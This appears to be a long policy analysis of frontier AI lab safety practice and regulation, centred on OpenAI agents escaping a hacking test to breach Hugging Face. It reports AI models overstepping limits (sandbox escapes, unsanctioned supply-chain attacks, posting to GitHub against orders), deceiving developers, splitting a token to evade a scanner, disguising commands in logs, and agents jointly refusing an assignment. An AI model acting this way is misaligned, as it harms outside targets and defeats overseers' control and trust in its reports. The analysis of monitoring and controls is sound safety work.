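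OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so only a small share joined the board. But one agent is enough to start a behaviour that spreads. If one agent in 10,000 would start a message board, a trial with 300 agents has about a 3% chance of including such an agent, while a run with 20,000 has about an 86% chance. Other agents can then join a board they would never have started themselves. Testers who multiply the rate seen in a small trial by the number of agents in a large run will therefore underestimate the danger.

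### The warnings OpenAI had

The message board of 8 July was not the first. On 12 May, an agent in training had left a note on the same server asking for a missing file, and other agents began to reply. OpenAI staff then had several chances to notice that isolation was failing:

| Date in 2026 | What staff or monitors noticed | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 26 May | An internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access | Agents went on using the board |
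| 27 June | A security alert led responders to ExploitGym agents using the server to communicate | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | The server had failed under heavy use, and responders found that agents had gained administrator control | OpenAI took it offline, fixed the known weaknesses and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI stopped ExploitGym and linked its agents to Hugging Face the next day |

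The agents reached the internet again on 8 July, one day after the restart, through a different weakness. They broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a worried customer to ask whether the attacker had affected OpenAI's data.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some signs and failed to act on others. Judging by the table, failing to act seems to have been the bigger problem. Responders knew about the message board on 27 June, but the leaders of incident detection and response did not grasp its significance when they dealt with the server in early July. OpenAI accepts that some signals could have triggered an earlier response.

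Most of this account comes from OpenAI itself. METR's assignment excluded the earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's handling of the attack, so METR's findings about the agents don't confirm OpenAI's findings about its own staff.

### Which review could have foreseen it?

The best opportunity was a review before the restart on 7 July. By then OpenAI knew that agents in this test had taken over the server meant to contain them. It repaired the weaknesses they had used, but that would have been enough only if there were no others. A reviewer with the power to refuse a restart would not have needed to imagine 700 agents attacking a company to ask why agents that had found one way out wouldn't find another.

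But this review would have worked only if someone had combined what the internal team saw in May with what the responders learned in June. OpenAI is now writing rules on who may pause work after an incident and who must approve resuming it.

A review of the test environment could have caught the problem even earlier. Staff would list every service the agents can reach, then check what each of those services can reach. On 8 May, an agent had already tried and failed to reach the internet through Artifactory. OpenAI could also have had its own models attack the server before giving thousands of agents access to it.

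Reviewers could also have examined the tasks. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898, and ExploitGym's creators had warned that some might be impossible. These unsolved tasks were 22% of the total but 93% of those that agents discussed on the board. Dropping them would have removed much of the reason to cheat, but some may be very hard rather than impossible, and testers need hard tasks to detect a new level of ability. A reasonable compromise would be to run the unsolved tasks separately, under stricter isolation and with fewer agents.

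The behaviour had also appeared in training. In one task, an agent had to set the time on a social media post through an interface that offered no way to do so. It took control of the machine, changed the time, and received a reward. OpenAI later searched the records of a training run that contributed to the research model and found that this kind of probing had become more common as training went on. A reviewer tracking the trend could have stopped the run or changed the rewards before anyone gave the model a hacking test.

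All of these reviews would have been a small burden compared with what followed. The harder problem is that testers deliberately remove protections that work. OpenAI found after the incident that its ordinary product software and instructions could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. Testers can still leave the model unrestrained inside the sandbox if they put strong, independent controls around the sandbox.

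### The same gap at other developers

KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists similar failures that other companies soon found. After reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs, Anthropic announced on 30 July that Claude had hacked three organisations. On 5 August, Meta said that its Muse model had hacked another company after a misconfiguration in a test by Irregular gave it internet access. On 18 September, after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal, Google reported that Gemini had broken into three companies in May. The model guessed passwords in one case and found credentials in a public repository in the other two.

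OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each gave models hacking tasks inside boundaries that were weaker than their staff thought. OpenAI's agents had to break out, whereas misconfigured tests at Anthropic and Meta had left the models connected to the internet. Before each test, a developer could run a program that tries to reach the internet from inside the sandbox, and cancel the test if the program succeeds. This would probably have prevented Meta's incident, but it would not have prevented OpenAI's, because direct access there was already blocked.

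The number of runs Anthropic searched also shows why nobody had noticed the breaches. If only three of the 141,000 runs involved a breach, a reviewer who read 1,000 random runs would have had about a 2% chance of seeing one. Developers need automated monitoring to find events this rare, preferably while the test is still running.

### New gates for training

After the attack, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from producing output in research jobs that could run code or use tools with internet access. It then decided job by job which ones could resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.

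OpenAI previously monitored the training and internal uses it considered riskiest, but not every run in which a model used tools. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Simple detectors examine a model's internal activity at every step and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators that use more compute.

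If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They must pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Before this rule, on 27 June, the on-call staff could let a suspicious test continue because they saw no need to stop it. Now they must stop if they are in doubt, which is the same reasoning behind a precautionary designation.

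OpenAI's September proposal goes further, with safety cases for training as the eventual aim. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace such documents to safety-critical industries. A safety case for training Juniper might argue that:

- Juniper cannot reach outside systems during the run.
- If it does, monitors will notice before it can do serious harm.
- Staff can stop it quickly once they know.

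The developer would then have to support each claim with evidence. On 7 July, OpenAI would have struggled to support the first claim, because agents had recently acted in ways that contradicted it.

The proposed guidelines cover much of what went wrong. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI wants developers to clean up their training tasks, penalise models for exploiting the test environment, and stop work if a model recognises tests more often than a set limit. The guidelines also call for developers to use versions of the model in training to attack the sandbox and every service it could reach. Those services would have included the package server. But the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, so they don't cover staff use of the finished model. A safety case can also leave out a route that nobody has thought of.

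Written rules are easier to skip than rules built into software. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a system OpenAI introduced in November. Every research job that uses a model as an agent must have an approved safety case and an identification number. Before the model produces output, the software running it checks with Control Room that the job may continue. If staff or a monitor has cancelled the job, the model stops within 35 seconds.

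Control Room also blocks every request if it fails. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, this applied to research on frontier models at launch, and OpenAI planned to extend it to other research within days. The company also keeps checking for models running outside the system.

This is a much stronger gate than a meeting, because a researcher who forgets the paperwork gets no output, but its value depends on what OpenAI accepts as a safety case. Six weeks earlier, the company had called full safety cases an aspiration, so the documents it now uses are presumably simpler.

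### The gate before internal use

On 18 November, OpenAI described a three-stage process in which internal use is a separate decision. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports that work stops automatically during training if monitors detect that the model has got online. Once the model is in internal use, staff can connect it to the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and other company systems, according to IT之家. OpenAI therefore tests the model's alignment at this gate.

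OpenAI had learned that it needed this from a model built to work alone for very long periods. The model had passed the company's existing checks, and a limited group of staff was using it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that staff asked it to improve the training of a small language model and post the results only to Slack. The project was public, and its instructions said to post results on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then posted the results on GitHub. Earlier models had stopped at the same barrier.

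OpenAI quickly closed the post, but competitors had already seen the method and used it in their own entries. This did little harm, but a leaked security flaw or biological design would also have been impossible to take back.

In another task, the model broke a password-like token into pieces so that a scanner wouldn't recognise it. Each step might have looked acceptable by itself, so OpenAI now monitors the whole sequence of actions. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, and trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks. It then replayed a small set of the earlier situations with the new safeguards on.

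The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses low severity. One missed command would have killed every process the model had permission to kill on that machine if it hadn't timed out. Reviewers should rate such a miss by what it could have done, because a similar command may not time out.

Like other tests, an alignment check before internal use is less reliable if the model recognizes it as a test. But this doesn't always make the model look better than it is. OpenAI studied models that often reason about what a test is checking for, and found that they respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better on the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the results were still useful for comparing models. OpenAI also tracks signs of misalignment throughout reinforcement learning, so reviewers can see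 the trend as well as the final result.

After the gate, monitoring continues. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that it covers all internal uses involving tools.

Anthropic's published rules are looser for internal use. They set a 30-day deadline for analysing a riskier internal model, but staff may already be using the model before the analysis is finished. In practice, Anthropic reviews some models early enough to hold them back from its own staff. In an essay on 30 November, Dario Amodei wrote of "costly delays" to internal as well as commercial launches, according to Scripps News. These delays are a good sign, but executives who decide on them case by case can also skip them. A rule that no employee may use a new model until a named reviewer approves it would be harder to set aside under pressure.

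### Preventing an escape and noticing one

OpenAI tested its new monitoring by replaying the records of the July attack. Business Today reports that, in the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

That would have left plenty of time to stop them, but the replay is limited evidence. OpenAI built the system after studying the attack, and agents in a recording can't change their behaviour to avoid a new monitor. The replay also tests only whether an alert appears, and when OpenAI had alerts in June and July, people decided to carry on. The rule that forces a pause may therefore matter as much as the better detectors.

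On 20 September, a model got past OpenAI's rebuilt isolation by using a mistake in the settings for DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, to contact an outside chatbot. Monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. Training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet.

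Prevention failed again in September, but detection was much better than in July, when OpenAI's agents had been online for 11 days before the alert that led staff to stop them. The September model used a new route, so the monitors evidently didn't depend on recognising the old one.

OpenAI can't tell from one success how often its monitors work, because a system that misses half of all escapes would still have an even chance of catching any single one. The company also knows only about the escapes that someone noticed. To estimate how many go unnoticed, it could stage harmless escapes without telling the people on duty and count how many they catch. It plans to use automated probes to check regularly that its controls work.

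Reviewers should judge prevention and detection separately because the two protect against different kinds of harm. A simple formula shows why:

expected harm = chance of escape × (immediate harm + harm per hour × hours until someone stops it)

Suppose staff used to need 11 days to stop an escaped Juniper and now need at most about 49 minutes: 15 minutes for an alert, three for a person to respond, up to 30 to decide and 35 seconds to stop the model. If Juniper does one unit of harm an hour, this reduces the harm from an escape more than 300-fold. But if it also does 100 units of harm immediately, perhaps by publishing something dangerous, the total falls only from 364 units to about 101. Faster detection can't do much about the immediate harm, so staff have to prevent it.

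Forty-nine minutes would have been fast enough in July, when the agents took almost 13 hours to get from a single machine to administrative control of several Hugging Face systems. It may be too slow for later models, which will probably work faster.

Preventing an escape also takes more foresight than detecting one. Prevention requires staff to find every way out before the model does, while detection only requires them to recognise that the model has crossed a boundary, whatever its route or reason. Detection is therefore particularly valuable for behaviour that nobody has predicted.

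Some harmful acts cross no such boundary. Using only the access staff gave it, a model that helps with research could alter a few numbers or steer them towards a useless idea. To catch this, monitors would have to recognise bad work, which is much harder than recognising an internet connection.

They would also need reliable records. METR found that agents had disguised the command they were running in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though always on a small scale. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. METR and OpenAI may be describing different records, but the disagreement still needs to be explained. In its September guidelines, OpenAI recommended storing transcripts so that nobody can edit them later. This protects an accurate record but doesn't help if the model falsifies an entry before the system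 stores it.

### Anthropic's 14-day wait

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused general releases of new advanced models. The company also delayed the early training of its next model by six weeks, from November to January. In the meantime, it is moving technical staff to safety, security and alignment, and building computing systems that better protect its models from theft.

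Amodei called the delay a proactive step rather than a response to a particular danger. That makes it more unusual than OpenAI's pauses, both of which followed an escape. According to KTVU, Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January. The company will judge its own progress, so outsiders will struggle to tell whether work resumes because the safeguards are ready or because the delay has become too expensive.

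Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to help research its successors. This delay addresses the danger that a flawed model passes its flaws on before anyone has examined it.

Staff can learn a lot about frequent behaviour in fourteen days. If Juniper completes 10,000 varied, monitored tasks a day for two weeks and never breaks an important rule, they could be fairly confident that it breaks such rules in fewer than about one in 47,000 similar tasks. They could also run many agents together for several days. Anthropic took three days to discover that a group of its agents had jointly refused an assignment, so a two-week trial could reveal behaviour like that.

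A 14-day watch is too short for most purposes. A full round of dangerous-capability tests can take about a month, and the METR researcher who tested Anthropic's monitoring needed three weeks. OpenAI's agents posted their first message on 12 May, used the server to reach the internet on 26 May, and attacked Hugging Face on 11 July. A 14-day watch that began with the first message would have ended on the day they first reached the internet, more than six weeks before the attack.

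Sabotage of research could stay hidden even longer. If Juniper planted a flaw in its successor's training data, staff might see the effect only after training the successor. A waiting period before Juniper does any such work can't reveal sabotage directly, although tests with invented research projects might show whether Juniper is inclined to try it. A model with hidden goals could also learn about the rule and behave well for two weeks. Anthropic could make that harder by varying the length of the wait and continuing the same checks afterwards.

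The wait has another benefit, whatever the tests find, because it slows development most when development is fastest. If a new generation of models takes eight weeks to build, and each has to wait two weeks before helping with the next, the cycle lengthens by up to a quarter. If AI shortens the work to two weeks, the same wait could double the cycle. The real effect will be smaller because staff can continue with older models in the meantime. If each model helps to build the next, the wait limits the chain to at most 26 generations a year.

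Whether the wait works as a safety gate depends on whether Juniper can start work automatically on day 15. If it can, staff who are still investigating an odd result will have to argue for an exception. Anthropic could instead keep Juniper out of research until a named reviewer signs a statement of what the tests found, which questions remain open and why the model may proceed.

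## What outside reviewers and laws add

When its 14-day wait ends, Anthropic will decide whether it has learned enough. Outsiders can check such a decision by testing the model or reviewing the company's argument that the model is safe. Several organisations already do this, usually because a company invites them. A regulator could also have the power to stop a release, but almost nobody outside the companies can currently stop one in advance.

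How much an outsider can contribute depends on access and timing:

| Outside work in 2026 | What the outsiders could use | When they published |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UK AI Security Institute's attack simulations with GPT-6 Astra | The model with its cyber classifiers off and its full chain of thought visible | More than three weeks after the release began |
| METR's review of the misalignment section in Anthropic's August risk report | The internal version of the report | About two months after the report |
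| METR's 11-week study of Anthropic's pace | Internal data, the private risk report and staff interviews | Four days before Mythos 5.2 came out |
| A three-week attack on OpenAI's internal monitoring by staff from METR and Redwood Research | The monitoring system | 22 October, with no release attached |

Companies often see outside testers' results before the public does. For example, METR published a summary of its tests of Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, the day Anthropic released the model, so METR had tested it earlier. But a company that invites testers can still release its model whatever they find.

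### The UK institute's test of Astra

OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute access to Astra before the public release. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal et al., 2026) describes the institute's evaluation. A supply-chain attack targets software that the victim depends on rather than the victim directly.

The researchers had a model write 100 scenarios. In most of them, Astra was partway through a difficult hacking exercise and had a summary of its earlier attempts, which had all failed. Its instructions named the networks it could attack. The internet was not among them but appeared to be reachable. Other AI models, mainly Claude Opus 5, simulated the computers and people Astra dealt with, so its actions could not harm anyone. The researchers ran each scenario five times.

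GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside open-source project in 29.2% of its runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did this in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. Astra invented identities to deceive developers, and sometimes offered a project harmless contributions before the malicious one.

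In the ten scenarios that had provoked the most bad behaviour in early testing, Astra also asked permission for a specific action in 82% of runs. The only reply was an automated message telling it to use its best judgement. Astra treated this as permission in 44% of runs, sometimes after noting that the message was probably automated.

These results are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's view that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor, Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that OpenAI's simulation of ordinary coding work produced 34 serious flags for Astra in 54,218 tasks and 73 for Sol. Astra also never attacked the surrounding infrastructure in OpenAI's honeypot test.

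The kind of task probably explains much of the difference. OpenAI's simulation covered everyday work, whereas the institute wrote scenarios to provoke one kind of misconduct. The institute's 29.2% figure therefore doesn't estimate how often Astra would do this in everyday use. Astra could easily misbehave less than Sol in ordinary work and more when stuck on a hacking problem.

Reviewers then need to know how common the difficult situations are. In OpenAI's simulation, Astra received about one serious flag per 1,600 tasks and Sol one per 740. Astra would still misbehave more often than Sol overall if more than about one real task in 320 resembled the institute's scenarios and had no classifiers to block an attack. The comparison is rough because the two tests count different kinds of misbehaviour, and an attack on a stranger's software is worse than most of what OpenAI flagged.

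The wording of the instructions mattered too. When the researchers added that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, full attacks in the ten worst scenarios fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. OpenAI's tests may have made the boundaries clearer. But people who give an agent a job will often forget to list everything it must not do, and four full attacks in 49 runs is still a lot after an explicit warning.

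The missing classifiers are a less complete explanation. The institute tested the model without the classifiers that OpenAI designed to block this activity, so its setup differed from the product that customers use. But OpenAI also ran its honeypot test without cyber safeguards and found no attacks.

Astra may also have realised that it was in a simulation. It sometimes gave this as its reason for going ahead, and Souly and colleagues think this belief may have driven some of the attacks. They still found the behaviour concerning, because Astra attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real, and some of its evidence that the scene was fake was wrong. In one case it called a file fingerprint synthetic because it counted 63 characters, when the fingerprint had 64.

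OpenAI's system card included results from an early version of this test, so OpenAI had some of the institute's evidence around the time of the release. That version was less realistic, and the institute's tools sometimes missed Astra's remarks about being in a simulation. The institute later improved the test but published the stronger results after the release had begun.

### Finding what nobody had seen before

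The institute built its scenarios from real incidents, including one in its own July tests, so its work is a good check on whether OpenAI's training had generalised beyond the Hugging Face attack. But the institute looked for only one type of misconduct, and it says that spotting failures no earlier model has shown remains an "urgent and open technical question".

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes an open-ended test on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI built without deliberately including a route for attackers. AISI gave models a goal but no method for reaching it. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra reached the goal in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The successful models formed hypotheses, designed experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behavior on any of its earlier ranges.

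These results also overstate what the models could do to a typical well-defended company. The institute had disabled the models' safeguards, there were no human defenders, and a mistake in the network's router let the models reach protected services more easily than planned. Still, giving a model a hard goal and watching what it does seems a good way to find new behaviour. The institute published its findings on 1 December, almost three months after OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra. A median run with that model took 42.6 hours and cost $429, so running time does not explain the delay, though building the network and checking the results presumably took much longer.

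### METR's reviews of Anthropic's arguments

METR has reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk reports since 2025. In this work it mostly judges whether Anthropic's evidence supports its conclusions.

The first review, by METR (2025), covered the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR saw both the redacted and unredacted drafts and agreed that the risk was very low. It published its review in October, five months after Anthropic released Opus 4.

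In March 2026 METR reviewed a similar report on Opus 4.6 and found the evidence generally clear, but asked for more analysis in places (*Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, 2026). Anthropic had given METR a revised version on 3 March, and METR expected the public report to be updated to resemble it.

METR was much more critical in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's claim that automated research posed very low catastrophic risk. It criticized the staff survey and concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. It reached the same conclusion in an updated review that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make. METR's conclusion was about the report's support for the claim, so the risk may still have been low.

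The reviews of the August report were more favourable about the level of risk. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the methods in the misalignment section but agreed that the risk was low. METR also agreed with the report's assessment of the risk from automated research.

Anthropic changed some of its reports during METR's reviews, but there is little sign that the reviews changed a decision about a model. Each review appeared after Anthropic had started using the models it covered. Anthropic's August report also described changes to its rules on redaction and on reviewing risk reports. METR's criticism may have contributed to those changes, but Anthropic could have made them for other reasons.

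The terms of a review affect how much readers can rely on its findings. For the misalignment review, Anthropic could redact METR's text or veto its publication. Jurkovic and colleagues report that Anthropic did neither, and that they made only minor changes after its comments. In the November review, Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose whether it had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on what was missing. Such disclosures help readers tell how much they have to take on trust.

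Reviewing a company's safety argument is a weak check on risks that nobody foresaw, because the company chooses what the argument covers. If Anthropic leaves a danger out of its report, a reviewer will notice only by thinking of that danger independently. METR tried a broader approach in a pilot with four companies in February and March 2026. Using access to the companies' best internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, METR wrote its own assessment of the industry. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies had no right to approve the publication, but METR had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability.

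Anthropic could get more from these reviews by arranging them earlier. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of a risk report, but Mowshowitz points out that it had not requested one for the August report. He suggests that the trust do so next time, which seems sensible, particularly if the review finishes before the company acts on the report.

### What current law requires

No American law on this list gives an official the power to approve or refuse a new model. The main differences concern internal use and risks that the company has not listed:

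| Rule | Risks the company has not listed | Internal use | Power to stop a model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | Mostly through incident reports | The company's framework must address it | None before release |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar to California | Similar to California | None before release |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Companies that sign the Code must look for further systemic risks | Partly, through the Code | The European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
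| White House accord | Left to the companies | Internal controls, by voluntary promise | None |

SB 53 mainly requires a large developer to follow its own published framework. The developer chooses its thresholds, but the framework must explain how it sets them and how it manages catastrophic risk from using its own models internally. The developer must also regularly send the state summaries of its assessments of that risk. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public in November, so the fine alone is unlikely to change its plans.

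The law defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must also happen in one of a few listed ways: expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes or cyberattacks by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control. Juniper's ability to unmask anonymous writers fits none of these, so its developer could leave that ability out of its framework and still comply.

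Incident reports depend less on foresight, because a company must file one after something has gone wrong. But California's definition of a critical safety incident is narrow too. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The attack on Hugging Face would therefore have to fit another part of the definition, such as the one covering a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

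New York's law largely follows California's but sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for incident reports. The legislature's original bill would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor's amendments removed the ban, the part of the bill that could have covered a danger missing from a company's framework.

The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Following the voluntary Code of Practice is one way to show that they are doing so. The Code includes a wider duty to look for risks to society and fundamental rights, so the developer would have to consider Juniper's unmasking ability if someone had noticed it. The Code also calls for independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions.

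The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can fine a company and restrict a model on the European market or withdraw it, but developers don't need its permission to release a model. The rules on internal use are less clear, because the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, while signatories to the Code promise to assess risk throughout a model's life.

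A law that makes companies keep their promises also gives them a reason to promise less. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin, whose criticisms Mowshowitz lists, says that Anthropic wrote a weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its scaling policy. That framework, he says, has no binding provisions on internal deployment. If he is right, Anthropic could describe how it handles internal use, as California requires, without committing to stop that use under any particular condition.

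Congress could also override the state laws. Calvin says a draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress would have overridden significant parts of them. A similar federal law could also override Illinois' SB 315, another state measure on frontier AI.

In September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for internal controls and outside auditors. It has no legal force. According to the Greek technology site InfoCom, Amodei welcomed the accord but argued that the public would be at risk if even one company abandoned its voluntary commitments.

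### Mandatory tests and embedded evaluators

Amodei's demands have become much stronger. In June 2025 he wanted a national standard under which companies would disclose how they test models and reduce risks, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*. In his essay of 30 November 2026, he called for mandatory testing by government agencies or by organisations those agencies license.

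Companies would also have to assess risks before training a model or using it internally, and publicly report serious incidents, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). A regulator could block a model that was too dangerous. States could pass stricter rules, and companies would be liable for harm even if they met the new requirements.

This would give an outsider the power that outsiders mostly lack today. But Amodei wants the government to block models that reach "certain capability thresholds" without matching improvements in safety, so someone would again have to describe the dangerous capability first. A law could add a general power to delay a model briefly when testers find something serious that no threshold covers. Companies would reasonably worry about vague objections, so testers should have to publish their evidence, or give it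 to a court if it is too sensitive.

His proposal for embedded evaluators depends less on thresholds. The evaluators would have "employee-like access" and judge independently how well a company follows safe practices. An evaluator who could read OpenAI's incident reports in early July might have connected the agents' message board with their takeover of the package server. OpenAI's own staff had the same chance and didn't make the connection, but an outsider would have had less reason to rush to restart the test.

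A request from outside reviewers can expose a problem before the reviewers start work. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff found a set of unsearched records while gathering material for METR in August. The records showed a fourth unauthorised intrusion, by an early version of Opus 4.6 in January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

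### Cost, secrecy and capture

Time is probably a bigger obstacle to outside review than money. METR raised about $71 million in commitments over six months for all its work, less than a thousandth of what Anthropic raised by going public. But Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 within ten weeks. If METR had begun an 11-week assessment when Mythos 5.1 came out, it would have finished after Mythos 5.2 was in use. Permanent embedded teams could keep up more easily because they would know the company's systems and could concentrate on what had changed.

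Secrecy is a more serious objection, because an evaluator with an employee's access could leak a company's methods or give attackers a way in. METR disclosed two security incidents from earlier in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other they probed METR's public systems. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but deeper access would make evaluators a more valuable target.

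Restricting what evaluators may publish protects the company but makes their conclusions harder for others to check. For example, 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* notes that Anthropic redacted most of METR's reasoning for its estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the company's recent speed-up. A second group of evaluators, with the same access and no role in the first assessment, could check such findings without making the evidence public.

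Tests can also do harm. In the UK institute's July tests, models attacked real targets after the institute had enabled live internet access and disabled the cyber classifiers on OpenAI's model. Mandatory testing would lead more organisations to run dangerous models with their protections off. Governments should therefore license testers partly on how well they can contain the models.

In Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video company Argil, objects that Amodei explains how to align AI but not how to align the officials who could shut it down. He also thinks large companies with many lawyers would shape the rules to keep out competitors. Applying the rules only to the most capable models would spare most small companies, but not a new company trying to catch up with the leaders.

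Outside evaluators can also come to favour the companies they assess. A company that chooses its evaluators, sets their terms and decides whether to invite them back has a lot of influence over them, even if nobody asks for a favourable report. A regulator could weaken that influence by assigning evaluators to companies, rotating them regularly, and paying them from fees that every large developer has to pay.

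## How the rules are rewritten as models advance

Anthropic wrote its scaling policy to deal with risks that did not exist yet. Anthropic recalls that language models were essentially chat interfaces when it published the first version in September 2023. The policy described AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of protections that become stricter as models become more capable. Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely blank, hoping to fill them in once it knew more. OpenAI similarly put off setting a safeguard standard for its Critical level until a model came close to it.

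Leaving these levels blank was reasonable, because a detailed ASL-4 from 2023 would have been written for chatbots. But the company then has to write the missing rules when a model has nearly reached the level they cover. By that time it knows a lot about the model, and it also knows what it would lose under a strict rule. Suppose Juniper is three weeks from release when its developer decides that the next threshold is badly worded. The staff may be right, but they may also want to release on time, and outsiders who see only the new wording can't tell which consideration mattered more.

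### Nine versions in under three years

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives the history:

| Version | Effective date | Main changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First policy, with the promise to pause |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Adds a threshold for AI research; stops fixing tests in advance |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Drops the promise to define the next level's tests early |
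| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Excludes more kinds of insider from the ASL-3 security standard |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Drops the promise to pause; adds risk reports and public goals |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Redefines the AI research threshold |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Redefines the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
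| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Redefines the AI research threshold again |

Some of these changes, such as the new threshold in 2024 and the trust's new power, made the policy stricter. But several others loosened a rule shortly before it would have applied.

Anthropic originally promised to define the tests for each level by the time it developed models at the level below, so it would have needed ASL-4 tests by the time it had an ASL-3 model. It dropped this promise less than two months before releasing Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3. The company explained that thresholds don't naturally fall into levels, which is true, since a model can be much closer to a threshold in biology than to one in AI research. It promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. This is a weaker promise because Anthropic can keep it without writing any new tests.

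The May 2025 change came even closer to the decision it affected. Previously, the only insiders that ASL-3 security didn't have to protect against were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. Version 2.2 extended this exemption to all sophisticated insiders, and later that month Anthropic applied the standard to a model for the first time. Anthropic argued that the biological danger came mainly from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft by one of the few employees capable of it. This is plausible, but Anthropic could have made the same argument months earlier, when the timing wouldn't have raised doubts about whether its security met the old standard.

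### The promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that keep the risk acceptable. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment, which explicitly required Anthropic to pause training temporarily if its models advanced faster than its safety procedures.

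Anthropic removed this commitment in February 2026. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had written that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed the AI research threshold, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it liked. The company was probably not trying to avoid an imminent pause, because crossing that threshold would have required a written case about the risks from misaligned models, and it had just published a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. The commitment was more likely to cause trouble at the higher levels that Anthropic had left blank.

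One of Anthropic's reasons for the change was that its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the same tests couldn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade rivals and governments to act, but a company is unlikely to persuade anybody if it isn't sure whether it has crossed one. This explains why the thresholds failed as a public warning, but it is a poor reason to drop the pause, because the old policy required stronger protections even when reviewers couldn't resolve the ambiguity.

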